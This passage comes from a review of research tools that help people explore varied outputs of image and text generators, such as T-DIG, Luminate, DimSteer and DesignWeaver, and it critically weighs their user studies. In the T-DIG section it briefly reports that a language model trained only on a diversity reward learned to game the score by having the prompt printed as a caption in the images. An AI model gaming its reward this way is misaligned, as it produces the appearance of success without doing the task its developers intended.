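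Three of the artists set up a single cell that held the seed or the guidance value for a whole sheet, so that changing it regenerated everything. One of the three, who wanted flat, logo-like graphics, searched for a seed that favoured a central object on a plain background, found number 7935 and reused it in later work. Two artists independently built sheets in which the language model filled columns with camera angles, lighting, animals or flowers, and formulas combined each row into a prompt. One of the two made 11,562 pictures of animal-plant hybrids this way. The artist who paired pictures with comic prompts preferred to write most prompts by hand.

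Most of this shows experts exploring a space they had already chosen. The best example of a goal changing is an artist who asked the language model for style words. "I didn't set out to make pixel art or watercolors," he said, but the lists and the grid helped him discover that he loved both. However, this is one artist's recollection, and someone who experiments with images for a living might have come across watercolour anyway.

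### Grids inside a tree

A spreadsheet suits a single experiment better than a search that keeps changing direction. For *PromptMap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) first watched six frequent users of image generators work with an ordinary prompt box that kept old prompts in a scrolling list. The users often wanted to return to an earlier attempt but had trouble finding it. PromptMap therefore draws the history as a tree, with each new prompt connected to the one it came from.

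Any prompt in the tree can become a grid. The user selects a word, marks it as a dimension and types alternatives. With two dimensions, the values run along the sides as in DreamSheets. A third dimension divides every cell into a smaller grid. In one example, the subject is a pig or a sheep, the style is Disney or Paul Klee, and each of the four cells then contains one version with a bright sky and one with a glowing moon. For *k* dimensions with *m*₁, *m*₂, … *m*ₖ values, the number of combinations is

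$$N = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_k$$

The pig and sheep grid has eight combinations, but five dimensions with four values each would produce 1,024. Guo and colleagues estimate that nested grids work for up to about five dimensions. To explore more dimensions, a user drags out one cell, such as the Paul Klee pig, and starts a new grid from it. The new grid keeps that subject and style and varies something else, such as colour. The resulting tree of grids records both the options people considered and where they narrowed them down.

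Unlike DreamSheets, PromptMap suggests no values. Its designers wanted to give users complete control and to avoid steering them toward popular prompts. As a result, it cannot help with a dimension the user has never thought of.

Eight people tried PromptMap for about 25 minutes each. Four were professors who teach visual arts, and all eight used generative models often. They agreed that PromptMap was easy to use and organised their exploration better than their usual tools, and several said it encouraged them to try more ideas. The study had no baseline, and these claims rest on the participants' remarks alone. Their view that PromptMap was easy to use is also hard to interpret, because it ran on a researcher's screen and the researcher carried out the more complicated operations when asked.

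Despite participants' praise, grids made up only about 17% of the points in their trees, and the rest were ordinary prompts. A layout also cannot show results that the model is unable to produce. Three people stopped because they thought the model could not improve the pictures any further, and a fourth struggled because she normally used specially tuned versions of the model.

### Random variation and chosen variation

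Many image generators return several pictures for one prompt, usually differing only in their random starting noise. The pictures can be less varied than they seem, because where the prompt leaves a choice open, the model tends to make the same choice in each one, as with the parent's bicycles. In 2026, the press also criticized the commercial tool Variant for results that looked alike.

People also differ in which variations they want to see. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) showed users pictures of people sitting at a table with laptops and books. One user wanted the laptops and camera angles to vary, another the people's activities, and a third their ethnicity. Repeated sampling gives all three the same set of pictures.

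T-DIG starts with such a set and lets the user name a dimension in ordinary words or choose a suggested one. The user also sets the number of pictures and how strongly they should differ. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each picture, giving the dimension a different value each time and keeping the rest of the request the same. T-DIG does not alter the image generator, so it also works with commercial models available only through a company's service.

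To measure the result, Khanuja and colleagues needed to know how much pictures differ in the respect the user cares about. They used a model trained on people's judgements of similarity, which can compare two pictures in a single named respect, such as pose. For a set of *K* pictures, they put the pairwise similarities into a table, divided it by *K*, and took its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, numbers that show how the variation is spread. From these they calculated the Vendi score:

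$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{k} \lambda_k \log \lambda_k\right)$$

The score estimates how many distinct pictures the set contains. It is 1 if all the pictures are the same in the chosen respect, and *K* if they have nothing in common. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 distinct pictures.

With repeated sampling, four pictures from the generator Qwen-Image counted as only about 1.4 distinct pictures in the respect the user had asked about. T-DIG at full strength raised this to about 2.1. Of the four generators the researchers tested most fully, the two newest produced the least varied pictures. The researchers note that developers usually optimise models for the quality of single images, which reduces variety. If so, generators that make better single images may be less useful for showing people what they could ask for.

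Adding more randomness does not solve this. CADS, an earlier technique, adds noise to the image generator's internal representation of the prompt. The researchers compared it with T-DIG using a general measure of how different the pictures looked and the Vendi score for the requested dimension, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen-Image, the pictures from CADS varied more overall than those from T-DIG (0.54 to 0.45) but less along the dimension the user requested (0.29 to 0.38).

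When the researchers trained T-DIG's language model to maximise diversity alone, its diversity score rose from 0.33 to 0.62, but its score for showing what the prompt asked for fell from 0.87 to 0.23. They therefore added penalties for straying from the request, for very long prompts, and for pictures that people would probably find worse. Without the penalty for worse pictures, the model learned to raise its score by having the prompt printed inside the picture as a caption.

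Human ratings provide fairly strong evidence that T-DIG increases variety. Fifty-eight users supplied 405 pairs of a prompt and a dimension. Separate raters then compared T-DIG's pictures with those of another method, shown side by side in random order, and scored each set out of 10. For variety along the requested dimension, T-DIG averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, depending on the image generator, while repeated sampling averaged between 2.4 and 3.9. A language model given the same instructions but no special training averaged between 5.6 and 6.9. So most of the improvement came from letting the user name a dimension, and the special training added the rest.

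The only evidence on whether users found the picture they were hoping for is their own opinion, and 89% said that asking for variations was more useful than accepting the default pictures. T-DIG could not reliably vary the camera angle, and about half the users complained that the strength slider was poorly calibrated.

### A map with directions

Users still need words to name a dimension, but they may notice that one chair looks friendlier than another without being able to say why. *POLYGANDR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets them point to examples instead.

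Their main demonstration uses StyleGAN2, an older kind of image generator that takes no prompts. It makes each picture from a *latent code*, a long list of numbers. PolyGandr samples 20,000 pictures of cats or faces and places them on a flat map, with similar pictures close together. The user can zoom in on a region, or drag a lens between pictures to see a blend that was not in the sample.

To change a picture, the user picks a starting point and two contrasting examples. With latent codes *z*₀ for the starting picture, *z*₊ for an example of what the user wants more of and *z*₋ for its opposite, the new picture has the code

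$$z_{\text{new}} = z_0 + \alpha\,(z_+ - z_-)$$

The difference in brackets is the direction of change, and a slider sets α, which is how far to move in that direction. If *z*₊ is an orange cat and *z*₋ a grey one, increasing α makes the starting cat more orange, so the user has created a dimension without having to name it. The system shows the intermediate cats and draws their path on the map.

However, two examples usually differ in more than one way. Li and colleagues made a direction for age from older and younger faces, but when they moved a woman's face far along it, her apparent gender changed too. They corrected this in a second view, where the user changes how much each nearby picture contributes to an example. Flattening more than 30,000 dimensions into a two-dimensional map can also bend straight paths and distort distances. Because the pictures on the map are random samples, most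 show what the model typically produces, and unusual results are rare.

PolyGandr has the least evidence behind it. The researchers demonstrated it themselves on faces, cats and chairs, then tried it with one expert in rotational kirigami, a way of engineering structures by cutting and folding sheets. The session suggested that the map could complement the expert's existing methods, and that users need a warning when a design becomes impossible to build. One session cannot show that a map helps people who lack a goal, especially since an engineer with a structure to design may already have one.

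### Two comparisons with a prompt box

Of the systems covered here, only Varif.ai and DeckFlow have been compared with a prompt or chat box in controlled studies, and those comparisons were set up differently.

Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues began *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) by asking eight people how they look for reference images. Most of them judged variety by specific properties, such as style or colour, and wanted to control how these were distributed across the images. One animator wanted most of the pictures to have a centred composition and a few to differ.

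In Varif.ai, someone who has generated ten pictures of doctors can add "ethnicity" as a dimension. A language model proposes values for it, and an image classifier assigns each picture to one of them. A bar chart shows the count for each value, for example that eight of the ten doctors appear to be white. The user drags the bars to the proportions they want. For the next set, Varif.ai picks values at random in those proportions and adds them to the prompts, and the chart shows whether the pictures changed as intended. This check is useful but can be wrong. One participant's chart kept showing the frogs in her pictures as green when most were other colours, and she suspected that the grass was causing the error.

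In the main study, 20 people who did not regularly use image generators each received a loosely defined task, such as finding varied pictures of doctors for an imagined children's book. Everyone used both Varif.ai and a version with only the prompt box. The researchers used a model to turn each picture into a vector, then measured *span*, roughly the distance from the average picture to the most unusual ones. Span averaged 0.65 with Varif.ai and 0.45 with the prompt box, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The original, unrevised prompt scored 0.35, so rewording it increased variety somewhat, but choosing dimensions increased it considerably more.

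This is the clearest measured improvement over a prompt box, but it is an improvement in variety, which is what Varif.ai's controls change. The result does not show that participants ended up with a better idea of what they wanted. They also spent longer with Varif.ai, about 10 minutes compared with 6, for nearly the same number of rounds. Michelessa and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of engagement, but it could equally be due to the effort of operating more controls.

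In another part of the study, the researchers told participants which dimensions to vary, and the span with Varif.ai rose to 0.80. One participant had never thought of changing the background behind the doctors and called it "a good idea". Participants seemed to handle a dimension well once they had it, but did not always think of it themselves. Some of the rise may come from practice, since everyone did the vaguer task first. The researchers did not test the prompt box with these more specific instructions because they expected it to be too tedious, so the study cannot show which tool is better for someone who already knows what to vary.

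The researchers also had GPT-4o write 50 varied prompts for each scenario without user input. The pictures made from these prompts had a larger span than those of most participants. But on the dimensions that participants had chosen most often, they covered the values less evenly than Varif.ai's did, especially for doctors and cars. This agrees with T-DIG's finding that greater overall variety does not guarantee the variety a person asked for. The check was small, though, covering three dimensions per scenario, and one of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand.

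DeckFlow, by Croisdale, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeckFlow*, was compared on both an open and a closed task.

DeckFlow takes a goal such as "Chinese style landscape, with traditional pavilion" and breaks it into labelled parts, including style, subject and lighting. It may leave a label such as "natural features" empty, which shows the user a choice they have not made yet. It then produces a grid of nine pictures. The first row comes from the user's parts joined together, the second from a language model's smoother rewrite, and the third from a small model that writes more adventurous prompts. The user can also group a few favourite pictures, get a description of what they have in common, and use it in the next request.

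Sixteen engineering and computer science students used DeckFlow and ChatFlow, a chatbot that the researchers modelled on ChatGPT. ChatFlow was a reasonable comparison because it used the same image generator as DeckFlow and could also make many pictures at once. Each student had up to 10 minutes per task with each tool. In the open task, they made a picture for their dining room or of a place where they might like to live. In the closed task, they had to reproduce a given picture as closely as possible.

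Croisdale and colleagues report that all participants preferred DeckFlow on the open task. One said that "something creative would be way easier" with it, because it produced so many pictures so quickly. Neither tool was a clear favourite on the closed task. The students thought DeckFlow's pictures came closer to the target but were equally satisfied with both tools' results. These are the students' own ratings, and the study did not include blind judging of the pictures.

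The pattern fits the theory, since a grid should help most when the goal is still open. But the grid may not be the only reason for it, because DeckFlow also split up the goal, wrote the prompts and kept earlier attempts in view, and the study did not test these features separately. In a second study, seven students used DeckFlow for text, pictures and sound, with no chatbot for comparison. One of them said of unsatisfactory results, "it helps me know what I want, because I know what I don't want." This describes closing an intentionality gap well, but it is only one student's remark.

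Students who already had a target sometimes found the variety a nuisance. One who was trying to copy a picture said it worked against her because she wanted something very specific. She found ChatFlow better at keeping her focused on one image that she could adjust, and seven of the 16 students made a similar point about its single conversation. Others had trouble getting ChatFlow to make the changes they wanted. One student asked for six birds instead of four and got seven birds and an extra branch.

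## Luminate: forty drafts sorted by dimensions such as tone and genre

People can't compare a dozen stories at a glance, as they can with pictures, so a tool that offers many versions of a text has to help users find the promising ones without reading them all. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a language model list the ways the texts could differ before it writes any of them. The paper appeared at the same conference as DreamSheets and the gulf of envisioning paper.

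### From one rabbit to forty

Suh and colleagues' running example is the request "write a story about a rabbit". A chatbot might return a story about Flora, a curious white rabbit who lives in a meadow and has an adventure underground. The model added details the user hadn't asked for, such as Flora's curiosity and the meadow. A user who dislikes Flora may ask for a reserved rabbit named Jim, and then try Jim in several settings. The user has learned that personality matters, but every further story is about a reserved rabbit. The researchers regard this as design fixation. They doubt users can avoid it by listing the dimensions themselves, because earlier research found that even experts struggle to do this in their own fields.

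Luminate produces its drafts in four steps:

1. The user types a request, and a language model proposes dimensions with a list of values for each. For the rabbit story, it proposes plot, setting, genre, character type, tone and originality. The values for genre include mystery, romance and horror. Some dimensions are graded, with levels running from "least" to "most".
2. For each draft, the software picks one value at random from every dimension, for example a mystery set in a forest with a suspenseful tone.
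3. The model writes each draft from the request and that draft's values. It also writes a title, keywords and a summary.
4. The drafts appear as a cluster of dots next to a text editor. As the user zooms in, the dots turn into titles, then keywords, summaries and finally full texts.

The paper follows a fictional children's author, Chris, who starts with no idea beyond having seen a rabbit that morning. The title "Mystery Rabbit" catches his eye. He had never thought of making the rabbit the villain, but when he zooms in, he finds a brave squirrel investigating a rabbit who seems to be up to no good.

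Chris then sorts the drafts by genre, and the dots move into columns. When he sorts by setting instead, he is surprised to find stories set underwater. If he chose two dimensions, the dots would form a grid like those in DreamSheets, except that a cell could hold several drafts or none. Chris can ask for more drafts like one he enjoyed, or for more with particular values. He can also add his own dimension, such as time period. Luminate then proposes values, such as Victorian and medieval, and revises the existing drafts to fit.

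### How much of the design space the drafts cover

In their user study, Suh and colleagues set Luminate to generate 40 drafts per request, using up to five named dimensions with up to eight values each and up to three graded dimensions with five levels. At those limits, the number of possible combinations is

$$8^5 \times 5^3 = 32{,}768 \times 125 = 4{,}096{,}000$$

Forty drafts cover about one in 100,000 possible combinations of dimension values, so they cannot literally give a comprehensive view of the design space. One participant nevertheless enjoyed seeing "everything", and all of them agreed that the map helped them understand the space comprehensively.

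But nobody needs to read four million rabbit stories, and the drafts cover single dimensions much better than they cover combinations. If a dimension has eight equally likely values, the chance that a particular value is missing from all 40 drafts is (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.5%. The same reasoning gives the average coverage when a user considers several dimensions together:

| Dimensions considered together | Possible combinations | Combinations that appear in 40 drafts, on average |
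|---|---|---|
| one with eight values | 8 | 8 |
| two with eight values | 64 | 30 |
| three with eight values | 512 | 39 |
| all eight dimensions | 4,096,000 | 40 |

A user who sorts by setting will therefore almost certainly see every setting on the list, but a particular pair of values, such as an underwater mystery, has only a 47% chance of appearing among the 40 drafts. This matters when a user would like a value only in combination with certain others. Chris might dislike a villainous rabbit in a suspenseful story and love one in a comic story. If the comic version isn't among the 40 drafts, he can still ask for it, but only if he thinks of it himself.

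These figures count only the dimensions that the model proposed, and some of those were useless. Luminate always offered creativity as a graded dimension, though writers rarely want a less creative text. It proposed gender as a dimension for a request about what the world thinks of Peruvian food. If the model omits a dimension, users will not see it unless they add it. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), which introduces a system that draws on ideas from distant subjects, argues that tools such as Luminate help people explore alternatives, but only within the way they already frame the task.

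Drafts with different labels may also read very similarly. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that answers to creativity tests were more alike across language models than across people. Assigning random values should make Luminate's drafts more varied, but Suh and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

### Fourteen writers try the map

The 14 participants were professional writers who had an average of seven years' experience and had all used ChatGPT. After a 25-minute tutorial, each had up to 25 minutes for a task that suited their background, such as advertising copy, a short story or a poem. They gave Luminate an average score of 82.16 out of 100 on the Creativity Support Index, with the highest marks for exploration. Ten of the 14 preferred it to ChatGPT for creative writing.

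The study had no baseline, so participants based their preference on memories of using ChatGPT for other work. Suh and colleagues also limited each draft to 150 words, which may have counted against Luminate because some writers wanted longer texts.

The writers used the map less than one might expect. On average, they entered 4.3 prompts, enough to produce about 170 drafts, and examined 13.8 drafts. They clicked the button for choosing a dimension an average of only 1.8 times, and some never clicked it. Only five of the 14 writers used the dimensions to generate more drafts. Most worked much as they would with a chatbot, building on one result with another prompt. One writer found a story about friendship, asked for profiles of the five friends, and then asked for a closing paragraph.

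Writers could still learn from the dimensions without sorting by them, because their names and values appeared on the screen. All 14 agreed that the dimensions helped them reflect on what mattered for their task. One, who had to write an email asking a translator to leave a project, said the dimensions prompted them to think about the level of empathy, which they never normally considered. The same writer preferred ChatGPT overall because it was simpler. The list of dimensions may therefore have been useful even to people who had little need for a map of 40 drafts.

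Thirteen of the 14 also agreed that they could now foresee the range of responses a prompt might produce. This suggests that the gulf of envisioning had narrowed, but it relies on the writers' own judgement after a short session. Suh and colleagues could have tested it by asking the writers to predict how the drafts would differ before they ran a new prompt.

Eight of the writers then used Luminate freely for about two weeks. All eight still preferred it for brainstorming and creative tasks, though some chose ChatGPT when they needed longer, more detailed text. A writer with more than 30 years' experience found Luminate most useful when starting from a blank page, and ChatGPT more useful once there was an idea to develop. The eight writers' continued preference suggests that their enthusiasm was not just due to novelty. However, they had accepted an invitation to continue, and several had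 already shown strong interest in the tool.

### Comparisons with a chat box

Later studies made the comparison that Luminate lacked, but with different tools. In *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025), a language model also proposes dimensions, but users see one text instead of 40 drafts. Small boxes around the text each represent one aspect of it, such as the threat in a story or the tone of an email. The model suggests up to four boxes at a time, with up to three values in each. Users can also create their own boxes. They drag the ones they want onto a canvas, choose values, and have the model rewrite the text to match.

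Eighteen people, only one of them a professional writer, used both PromptCanvas and a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT. Both tools used the same language model, and with each, participants had five minutes to write an email or letter and ten to write a short story. PromptCanvas scored 82.09 on the CSI and the chatbot 61.65. Luminate's score was almost the same as PromptCanvas's, but the two scores came from different people doing different tasks, so the similarity does not show that the tools are equally good. The chatbot's low score does make it less likely that writers would rate every competent AI tool in the 80s.

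Participants entered an average of 4 prompts with PromptCanvas and 11 with the chatbot, and found PromptCanvas less mentally demanding and less frustrating. One participant had imagined only a dystopian future for a story about AI robots, but the suggested boxes led them to add a plot about AI interfering in national politics, which they said they couldn't think of without the boxes. The proposed dimension slightly changed this participant's goal. The study had no blind ratings of the texts, so it cannot show that the stories got better.

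Luminate and PromptCanvas both prompt a model to name dimensions that might matter, while *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) looks for them in a set of drafts. A small language model writes 30 versions of a text, and DimSteer records the model's average internal state, a long list of numbers, for each one. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find up to three directions in which the 30 lists differ most. A second model reads the versions at either end of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality".

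Each direction becomes a slider. When the user moves sliders, DimSteer changes the model's internal state *h* as it writes each word:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{v}_k$$

Here v̂ₖ is the direction for slider *k*, scaled to length 1, and αₖ is the slider's setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by the length of *h* keeps the change in proportion to the original state. PolyGandr's sliders also add a direction to a list of numbers, but its users have to find two contrasting examples first.

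Sixteen people revised the same five drafts with DimSteer and with a prompt box that used the same model. Before seeing the sliders, they wrote down what they intended to change, a precaution few studies of these tools have taken. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

The participants' comments suggest two explanations. One person wanted a thunderstorm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and was pleased to find a slider called "Dissonance", saying "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Another had asked for "more seriousness" in a workplace message and recognised "Formality" as the right word. Both knew roughly what they wanted but lacked a word for it, so the sliders were closing an instruction gap. A third did not know what to ask for and chose "Vividness" and "Sensory" as things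 to try, which is closer to an intentionality gap. Mallavarapu and Gu do not report how common each case was.

DimSteer reduced effort but didn't make participants feel more successful. The median effort rating fell from 6 with the prompt box to 2 with DimSteer on a seven-point scale, and the average time per task fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2, but the median success rating was 6 with both tools. Participants split eight to eight on which tool they would rather use for their own writing. Those who chose the prompt box valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted. The researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders when using DimSteer, though the full system also accepts prompts, so the split may understate its appeal.

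Mallavarapu and Gu also asked eight other people to compare DimSteer's dimensions with ones proposed by the chatbot model GPT-5.6 Luna, without telling them which were which. They found similar shares useful (81% of DimSteer's and 84% of the chatbot's), but they found 29% of DimSteer's both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. Asking a model for dimensions, as Luminate does, therefore seems to produce useful suggestions but fewer unexpected ones. The comparison was small, and people judged only the dimensions' names, without trying the sliders.

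*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a tool that turns preferences already stated in a prompt into sliders and menus. Twelve users matched target preferences more precisely with it than with prompts alone. The tool helps people who know what they want to vary, whereas Luminate is meant for people who don't.

*ResearchCube* (2026) presents dimensions as trade-offs between research ideas. In a study with 11 researchers, the dimensions helped participants resume work when they were stuck, and choosing and defining dimensions made them think harder about how to judge an idea. Deciding which dimensions matter is part of forming a goal, which is a reason not to automate the whole process.

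Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) object in *NexusAI* that Luminate treats each idea as an indivisible whole. A writer who likes the villain of one story and the ending of another has to combine them by hand. NexusAI breaks ideas into what they are, how they work and why they are valuable, so that users can recombine the parts. Fourteen people tried both NexusAI and a baseline, and Wang and colleagues report that NexusAI improved exploration and reduced mental effort.

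### The number of options

Several of Luminate's users found 40 drafts overwhelming. This is *choice overload*, in which having more options makes choosing harder or less satisfying. Reading 40 drafts of 150 words each would take about 25 minutes at an ordinary speed, which was all the time allowed for the task. Two participants suggested starting with fewer, simpler drafts and offering more once users understood their needs better. Following this suggestion, Suh and colleagues proposed starting with one to three drafts.

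Users disagreed about the right number of suggestions even in PromptCanvas, which offers four at a time. Most were content with four, but one thought two would be better if they were more accurate, and another wanted two or three more.

Experiments with shorter texts support offering more than one option. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), people who wrote with a language model rated a single suggestion as more distracting and less helpful than a list of three, but writing with three suggestions took longer than writing with none. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) compared zero, one, three and six suggestions in a study of 156 people writing emails. Seeing several suggestions helped them find ideas but made them less efficient. These suggestions were phrases, which people can read in a second or two, so several whole drafts would probably slow writers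 down more.

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drone designs. The students were less accurate with 8 or 16 designs than with 2, but overload may not explain the difference. Each number of options came with a different design problem, and the problems may have differed in difficulty. Guessing would also be right half the time with 2 designs and only one time in 16 with 16. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test the number of options.

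Their study raises another doubt about showing people a wide range of options. In the problem with two drones, 155 students chose the odd-looking one when they saw only performance figures. When they also saw pictures, 55 of them switched to the conventional design, although the odd-looking one had better figures. Some may have had sensible worries about flaws that the simulator missed. Still, a tool can show people an unusual option without getting them to consider it seriously.

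The most relevant later experiment is in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which studies data analysis by AI agents. An agent can analyse the same data in several reasonable ways and get very different answers. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, relied on it too heavily, much as a writer may stay close to the first draft. Seeing alternatives helped, but with diminishing returns between three and nine. People who saw several alternatives also reported a higher mental load, although a small part of the increase was effort associated with useful thinking.

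None of these experiments varied the number of full drafts that writers see while they are still deciding what they want. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how the presentation of several AI outputs affects people's choices than to how those outputs influence their ideas. The obvious test for Luminate would be to give writers the same dimensions with 3, 8 or 40 drafts.

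Eight drafts would be a sensible number to include. Luminate needs many drafts partly because it picks values at random, so it repeats some and may miss others. If it instead gave the first draft the first value of every named dimension, the second draft the second value, and so on, eight drafts would show all eight values of all five dimensions. They would show far fewer pairs of values than 40 random drafts, but a writer could read all eight in about five minutes and then ask for more of whatever looked promising.

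## DesignWeaver: a palette of design terms drawn from example images

Luminate proposes its dimensions before there is anything to look at, but people who hire a designer usually start from things they have already seen. For *DesignWeaver*, Tao, Liang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experienced designers, in fields from furniture to landscape architecture, about how they work with clients. Few clients could say precisely what they wanted. Instead, they brought photographs, fabric swatches and colour samples, or circled the parts of a sketch they disliked, and the designer had to work out what these choices had in common.

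The designers answered with pictures of their own. One usually presented "three strong options" and explained what set each apart. Another offered versions that differed in cost, material and looks, to find out what the client wouldn't give up. Designers also had to lower expectations by explaining why clients couldn't have materials they had seen on TikTok, or colours that cost more than twice their budget.

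### Judging and making several designs at once

Experiments from before generative AI suggest why comparison helps. For *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues asked 48 students and recent graduates to try paper mock-ups of a home heating and cooling controller. One used round dials, one used drop-down lists, and one used timelines with sliders. Thirty-six people tried a single mock-up, 12 for each design, and the other 12 tried all three.

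Each design scored lower among people who had seen all three. On a ten-point scale, the dials fell from 9.08 to 8.13 and the timelines from 7.92 to 6.89. The lists fell from 8.83 to 8.39, which was not quite statistically significant. People who had seen all three also made more than twice as many negative comments about the timelines, the lowest-rated design. Three of these 12 people rejected a design outright, and none of the other 36 did.

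Tohidi and colleagues think that people who see a single design are reluctant to disappoint its designer. That would matter less with an image generator, because there is no designer to disappoint. But seeing alternatives also gives people something to judge a design against, and that benefit should still apply to generated images.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, seeing three designs did not lead people to suggest more substantial improvements. The researchers concluded that participants lacked the training, experience and language to propose changes. Comparing designs helps with the intentionality gap, but people may still lack the words to ask for something better.

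In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) studied people who made the alternatives themselves. Thirty-three people, none of them professional designers, each made five trial banner ads for a magazine and then a final one. Seventeen worked in series and received a critique after every trial. The other 16 worked in parallel. They made three trials before receiving critiques of all three, then made two more. Both groups had the same amount of time and the same number of critiques.

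The researchers ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's advertisements received 445 clicks per million views, and the serial group's received 398. Judges who did not know which group had made each advertisement gave the parallel group 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group 21.7. Separate raters found that each parallel designer's six advertisements differed more from one another than each serial designer's did. Parallel designers also gained 2.5 points on a 20-point measure of confidence in their ability, compared with 0.4 for the serial group. Eight of the 17 serial designers took the feedback as negative, but no parallel designer did.

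The advertisements got over a million views, but the evidence from clicks is weaker than that number suggests, because there were only 33 advertisements and a few strong designs could raise a group's total. Designers whose advertisements varied more did not get more clicks or higher ratings, so variety may not be what helped. Parallel designers could also compare several critiques at once, which may have taught them more about design. A follow-up, *Prototyping Dynamics* (Dow, Fortuna and colleagues, 2011), had people share either three advertisements or only their best one with a partner, and reported better results from sharing three.

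### One chair, from prompt to picture and back

Steven Dow, who led both of these studies, also co-authored DesignWeaver. The tool shows several designs at once, as the designers in the interviews did, and adds words for describing them. Its screen has a prompt box, a gallery of generated images, a folder for favourites, and a palette. Each row of the palette is a dimension, such as "aesthetics", with clickable tags such as "minimalist".

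A user starts by uploading a brief. The language model GPT-4o picks the three design dimensions it rates most important and writes three to five tags for each. In the user study, the brief was an email from David, a fictional architect who wants ten minimalist dining chairs made of solid oak. They should be in neutral tones with an occasional bold accent, and gentle on his floor. DesignWeaver turned this email into rows of tags for aesthetics, sustainability and functionality.

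Suppose the user then types "a dining chair that is cozy, modern and wooden". Clicking "minimalist" makes GPT-4o add a sentence saying the design embraces a minimalist aesthetic. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, returns three chairs. The user likes the second without quite knowing why, saves it as a favourite, and clicks its information button.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, now examines the picture. The palette highlights the tags that already apply to it and shows up to five new ones with dashed outlines. One of these might be "curved backrest", in a new row called "ergonomics". A single click keeps the tag in the palette and a double click also puts it into the prompt, which might then read:

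> A cozy, modern dining chair made of light oak. The design embraces a minimalist aesthetic. A curved backrest supports the lower back during long dinners.

The user could already see the curve, but now has a term for it and can ask for a deeper curve or a straight back. The new row may also remind the user that a chair for dinner parties has to be comfortable. If the user likes none of the tags in a row, they can ask the model for five more, or for five new dimensions.

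The details of this example are invented, but one participant had a similar experience. An image tagged "sustainability" and "minimalist" led them to consider ergonomics, which they had overlooked.

However, the tags describe the picture, not the user's reason for liking it. Someone drawn to a chair's thin legs may get tags for its curved back and oak, and follow those instead. PolyGandr's users partly avoid this by choosing two contrasting examples, but they don't get a word for the difference.

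### Fifty-two novices and one client

Tao and colleagues tested DesignWeaver in a between-subjects study of 52 people aged 19 to 31. Twenty-nine had no design experience and 20 had up to a year. Forty-one had never used an image generator. Participants spent five minutes with David's email, a description of him, sketches and mood boards, then had about 15 minutes to generate chairs and a few more to choose the best one. The baseline had the same prompt box, gallery and favourites folder, but it had no palette or information button and did not process the brief.

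The analysis covers 27 people who used DesignWeaver and 25 who used the baseline. The researchers compared the groups with a test based on a statistic called *U*. For *n*₁ people in one group and *n*₂ in the other, *U* counts the pairs, one person from each group, in which the first has the higher score (a tie counts as half). Dividing it by the number of pairs gives an effect size that is easy to read:

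$$P = \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}$$

Here *P* is the chance that a randomly chosen DesignWeaver user scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline user, so 50% means no difference. There are 25 × 27 = 675 pairs of people. For the experts' scores, the pairs are of individual ratings rather than people.

| | Baseline | DesignWeaver | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per prompt | 23.7 | 48.2 | 86% |
| Different design terms per prompt | 10.6 | 24.5 | 91% |
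| Different design terms per session | 22.7 | 44.4 | 92% |
| Image diversity (1 minus mean similarity) | 0.097 | 0.137 | 77% |
| Novelty of final chair, experts (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.09 | 59% |
| Fit with the brief, experts (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 55% |
| Help with the first prompt, users (1–7) | 3.92 | 6.19 | 83% |
| Ease of turning ideas into prompts, users (1–7) | 4.88 | 5.63 | 65% |
| Satisfaction with the images, users (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.59 | not reported |

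The two groups differed most in their prompts, but GPT-4o wrote much of the DesignWeaver group's text. All 27 people in that group began with a prompt built from tags, only 12 edited their prompts by hand, and one click could add a whole sentence. The baseline group had to type or paste everything. The researchers excluded one baseline user who pasted in a large part of the brief. Including that user would have distorted the averages, but pasting from the brief was a sensible way to get a detailed prompt.

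Longer prompts are not necessarily better either. In *Prompting for Products* (Chong, Lo and colleagues, 2024), 15 people designed bicycles with an image generator. The ratings of the designs were more closely related to the goals the prompts addressed, such as whether someone could build the bicycle, than to the prompts' length.

Six design experts rated the final chairs without knowing which tool had produced them. They found DesignWeaver's chairs more novel, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. The reported significance (*p* = 0.002) overstates the evidence because the test treats the six ratings of each chair as independent, though they all concern the same picture. The difference in fit with the brief was not significant (*p* = 0.059), although the researchers discuss it as if it were. The reported values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected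 direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, DesignWeaver's advantage in turning ideas into prompts would also narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

DesignWeaver users added an average of 3.1 dimensions and 19.1 tags to their palettes. One said the palette contained "dimensions that I wouldn't typically think about for chairs". But the most common addition was comfort, which 22 of the 27 users chose and David's email had already requested. Only six people used the information button to find an image's tags, and only five created their own dimensions and tags, so most additions probably came from the model's recommendations. The study therefore provides little evidence about the tool's most distinctive feature, learning design terms from an image one likes.

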